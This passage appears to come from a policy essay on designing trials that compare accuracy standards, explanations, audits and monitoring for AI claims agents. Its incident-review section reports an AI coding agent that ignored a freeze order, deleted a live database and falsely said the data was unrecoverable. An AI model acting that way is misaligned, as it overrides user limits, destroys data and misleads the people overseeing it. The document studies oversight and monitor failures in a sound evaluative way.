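The faults also have to differ from one another. AuditBench has thousands of attempts but only 14 behaviours, so it is better for comparing tools on those behaviours than for predicting their performance on new ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) comes closer to the necessary size, with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30, and together the reviewers found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A trial of the claims agent should include omissions too, such as a refusal letter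 that leaves out the old note about the claimant.

Litvak's pooled result also matters to a regulator who can afford two tools. The second tool should be the one that finds the most of what the first misses, which may not be the one with the second-best score.

A tool that flags everything will find every fault, so the trial also needs fault-free systems. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 30% takes about 62 fault-free copies per tool. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but Shenoy and colleagues did. They calculated that if only 1% of projects were faulty, about 1.6% of the audits that raised suspicion would be of faulty projects.

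People may notice an AI system's error without changing their own decisions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21% of the time) than after seeing a correct rating (17%). The trial should count how often people change their decisions, as well as how often they suspect an error.

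### A trial with the claims agent

The regulator could plant faults in copies of the claims agent and give each of four teams the same number of staff hours to find them and propose repairs. One team would run accuracy tests, another would read tested explanations, a third would audit the agent, and a fourth would watch alerts while the agent settled simulated claims. For every fault, the regulator would record whether each team found it, how many claims the agent had settled by then, and whether the proposed repair worked.

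The audits alone would take about 50,000 hours, at 350 hours for each of 82 faulty copies and 62 clean ones. Planting eight or nine faults in each of ten copies would reduce this to 3,500 hours. A false alarm would then be a fault that a team reported but that nobody had planted or could confirm. However, one fault may hide another or lead a team to it.

The choice of faults can determine which tool performs best, because a payment to an unverified account is easier for a monitor to catch and an unstaffed complaints desk is easier for an auditor. Supporters of each tool could nominate a quarter of the faults, using real incidents where possible, and the regulator could publish results for each kind of fault.

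The comparison also depends on the details of each method. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes simulations with a deliberately degraded AI system, in which audits that used earlier results to choose the next cases found weak spots much more often than audits with a fixed plan. A system could legitimately pass a weak audit, and readers could mistake the pass for proof that it was robust. Even if monitoring outperformed a fixed audit in an experiment, a better audit might still outperform monitoring.

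Even a perfect trial of this kind measures only how well the tools detect problems. It can't show whether the prospect of an audit makes insurers more careful, or whether they would fix the problems a tool found.

### Introducing a duty at random

To measure those effects, a regulator has to impose a duty on some firms before others and compare the harm. The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors is a good model. Zhang and Esposito, by contrast, had no unevaluated comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether evaluating the interview agent had caused its improvement.

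Suppose firms without the duty have one incident a year on average and the duty halves that. If incidents occur independently, the number of firm-years needed in each group is:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5)² ≈ 47

With 50 insurers, 25 in each group, the trial would take about two years. That estimate is optimistic, because the trial could easily take twice as long if some insurers are much more accident-prone than others. Detecting a reduction in incidents of only a fifth would take about 350 firm-years per group. For disasters that strike each firm once in 20 years, detecting a halving would take about 940 firm-years per group, or 38 years with these insurers.

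The regulator can test two duties at once on the same insurers. It would draw lots for monitoring and separately for audits, so that about a quarter of the insurers would have both duties and a quarter would have neither. Each duty's effect would be estimated using all 50 insurers. To find out whether the duties work better together than their separate effects suggest, the regulator would need about four times as many firm-years for an effect of the same size.

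A regulator that doesn't want to exempt any insurer permanently can phase in the duty for all of them in random order. It should compare insurers already under the duty with those not yet under it in the same month, because otherwise a new model might make the duty look more effective than it is.

Insurers that share a supplier pose a harder problem. If monitoring at one insurer reveals a fault and the supplier repairs it for all its customers, insurers without the monitoring duty benefit too, and the trial understates the duty's effect. The regulator could assign the duty by supplier instead, but there may be too few suppliers for a useful trial.

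### Why reported incidents can rise when harm falls

Incident reports are a treacherous measure of success, because monitoring changes how many incidents people notice:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed and reported

Suppose a group of insurers causes 100 severe errors a year and reports 20 of them. A monitoring requirement cuts the errors to 50 but raises the share reported from 20% to 60%. Reports rise from 20 to 30, so errors appear to have increased by 50% even though the requirement halved them.

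The best correction is to measure harm the same way in both groups, whatever the firms report. Reviewers who don't know which insurers have the duty could rework a random sample of files from each group. Distinguishing a 2% rate of wrong settlements from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 files per group, before allowing for differences between insurers. Severe errors are too rare to compare this way, so the regulator needs other methods for them.

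One way to estimate how many errors occur is to plant known errors and see how many each group reports. If the monitored insurers report 60 of 100 planted errors and 30 real ones, the regulator can divide 30 by 0.6 to estimate that 50 real errors occurred. If the other insurers report 20 of 100 planted errors and 20 real ones, the estimate is 100. This second estimate is rough, since uncertainty about the reporting share alone allows anything from about 70 to 150. The method also assumes that planted errors are as easy to notice as real ones.

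Another method estimates the total number of severe errors from the overlap between two sources. If the monitor finds 40, complaints reveal 30, and 12 appear in both, the estimate is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. This works if the sources are independent. If both mostly catch the obvious errors, they will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

Zhang and Esposito had this problem with support tickets, because only some users who experience a failure complain. They compared tickets about interviews with tickets about unrelated technical problems. This controls for changes that affect both categories, such as a general increase in users, but not for a change in people's willingness to complain about the agent itself. For an insurer, a new refusal letter that explains how to appeal could cause such a change.

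### Sandboxes and differences between countries

A regulatory sandbox lets a few firms test products under a regulator's supervision. The UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, chose seven projects from 51 applications for the second phase of its medical AI sandbox, which ended in March 2026. An outside research agency evaluated the programme through interviews, observation and surveys, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Participants were very satisfied, but they wanted the programme to produce clearer guidance, and technical experts recommended allowing 6 to 12 months for testing.

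The evaluation did not measure harm to patients, because even the "real-world" tests used old or synthetic data and kept the products out of patients' care. The sandbox was more useful for finding questions to test. The MHRA concluded that users may scrutinise an accurate system less as they get used to it, and that a statistically detectable change in performance may not matter clinically. One cancer-detection tool found about 91% of cases overall, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed.

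The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is running a similar scheme with products closer to the claims agent. Its second group of eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, began testing in April 2026. The uses being tested include payments by AI agents. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

Firms that volunteer for a sandbox are probably more careful than those that don't. When a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, the regulator could choose among them by lottery and follow the unsuccessful applicants as a comparison group. But a sandbox with seven firms followed for a year could detect only a very large effect on incidents.

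Comparing countries provides larger samples. Suppose the share of settlements that are wrong falls from 2.0% to 1.4% in a country that introduces a duty, and from 2.0% to 1.7% in one that doesn't. The estimated effect of the duty is the difference between the two falls, or 0.3 percentage points. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend and that both count mistakes the same way. International insurers may also apply the stricter country's rules everywhere, which would hide the effect.

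The EU AI Act will be a poor test of individual tools because its high-risk rules introduce accuracy requirements, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring together. If harm falls after December 2027, researchers may be able to attribute the drop to the rules as a whole, but they will struggle to say which part worked.

### Reviewing an incident

In an incident review, investigators try to work out which tool would have caught a failure in time. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced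 that the company would separate live databases from development databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

Scoring the agent on finished programming tasks would not have revealed this risk. Testing whether it obeyed an order to stop might have revealed it, but only with enough runs. If the agent disobeyed one in 1,000 such orders, 300 test runs would have had about a 26% chance of catching at least one failure.

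The agent's explanations did little good and some harm. It said it had "panicked" after seeing what looked like an empty database, but nobody could verify this. Its false statement about recovery could have persuaded Lemkin to give up. Explaining the command beforehand would have helped only if the agent had had to wait for approval.

A periodic audit could have caught the weakness, since an auditor who listed the agent's permissions would have seen that it could delete live data. The weakness was in the product's design, so even a yearly audit might have been frequent enough if done before July. A monitor that only raised alerts would have reported the deletion after it happened. A monitor that held destructive commands for approval would have prevented it, as would separate databases.

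On this reading, a limit on the agent's permissions would have been the best protection, and an audit would have been the most likely way to discover that the limit was missing. But this conclusion is easy to reach when we already know which command to look for. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing how an event turned out makes people think that outcome was more likely beforehand.

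A blind review reduces this risk. The regulator could cut off the records just before the failure, mix them with records of ordinary sessions, and ask reviewers which sessions they would stop. If they would stop nine in ten of the failed sessions but also half of the ordinary ones, the tool is less useful than the incident made it seem.

Public incidents are also a biased sample, because a failure that a tool prevents rarely makes the news. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording every defect in AI-generated research and code, along with its severity and whether someone found it during review, before release or afterwards. If insurers kept the same records for their AI agents, reviewers could count each tool's successes as well as its failures.

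### Predictions that could settle the dispute

Supporters of each tool should commit to predictions before a trial starts, including how large an effect they expect. People who believe that organisations owe claimants reasons regardless of the results have no effect to predict. In the table below, harm means errors that independent reviewers find in both groups, not the incidents that firms report.

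| Tool | What its defenders expect | Result that should change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy standards | Agents with better test results make fewer mistakes on live claims, and severe errors fall when firms must meet a limit | Test results don't predict live mistakes, or harm is the same with and without the standard |
| Explanations | Reviewers reject more wrong decisions without overturning more right ones, and more wrongly refused claimants appeal and win | Reviewers do no better with explanations than without, and wrongly refused claimants appeal no more often |
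| Periodic audits | Auditors find planted faults that monitors miss, and firms cause less harm in the year after an audit | At equal cost, audits find almost nothing that monitoring misses, and audited firms cause as much harm as others |
| Monitoring | Firms stop faults after fewer claims, and harm falls even if reported incidents rise | Alerts and reports increase but harm doesn't fall, or staff dismiss most of the true alerts |
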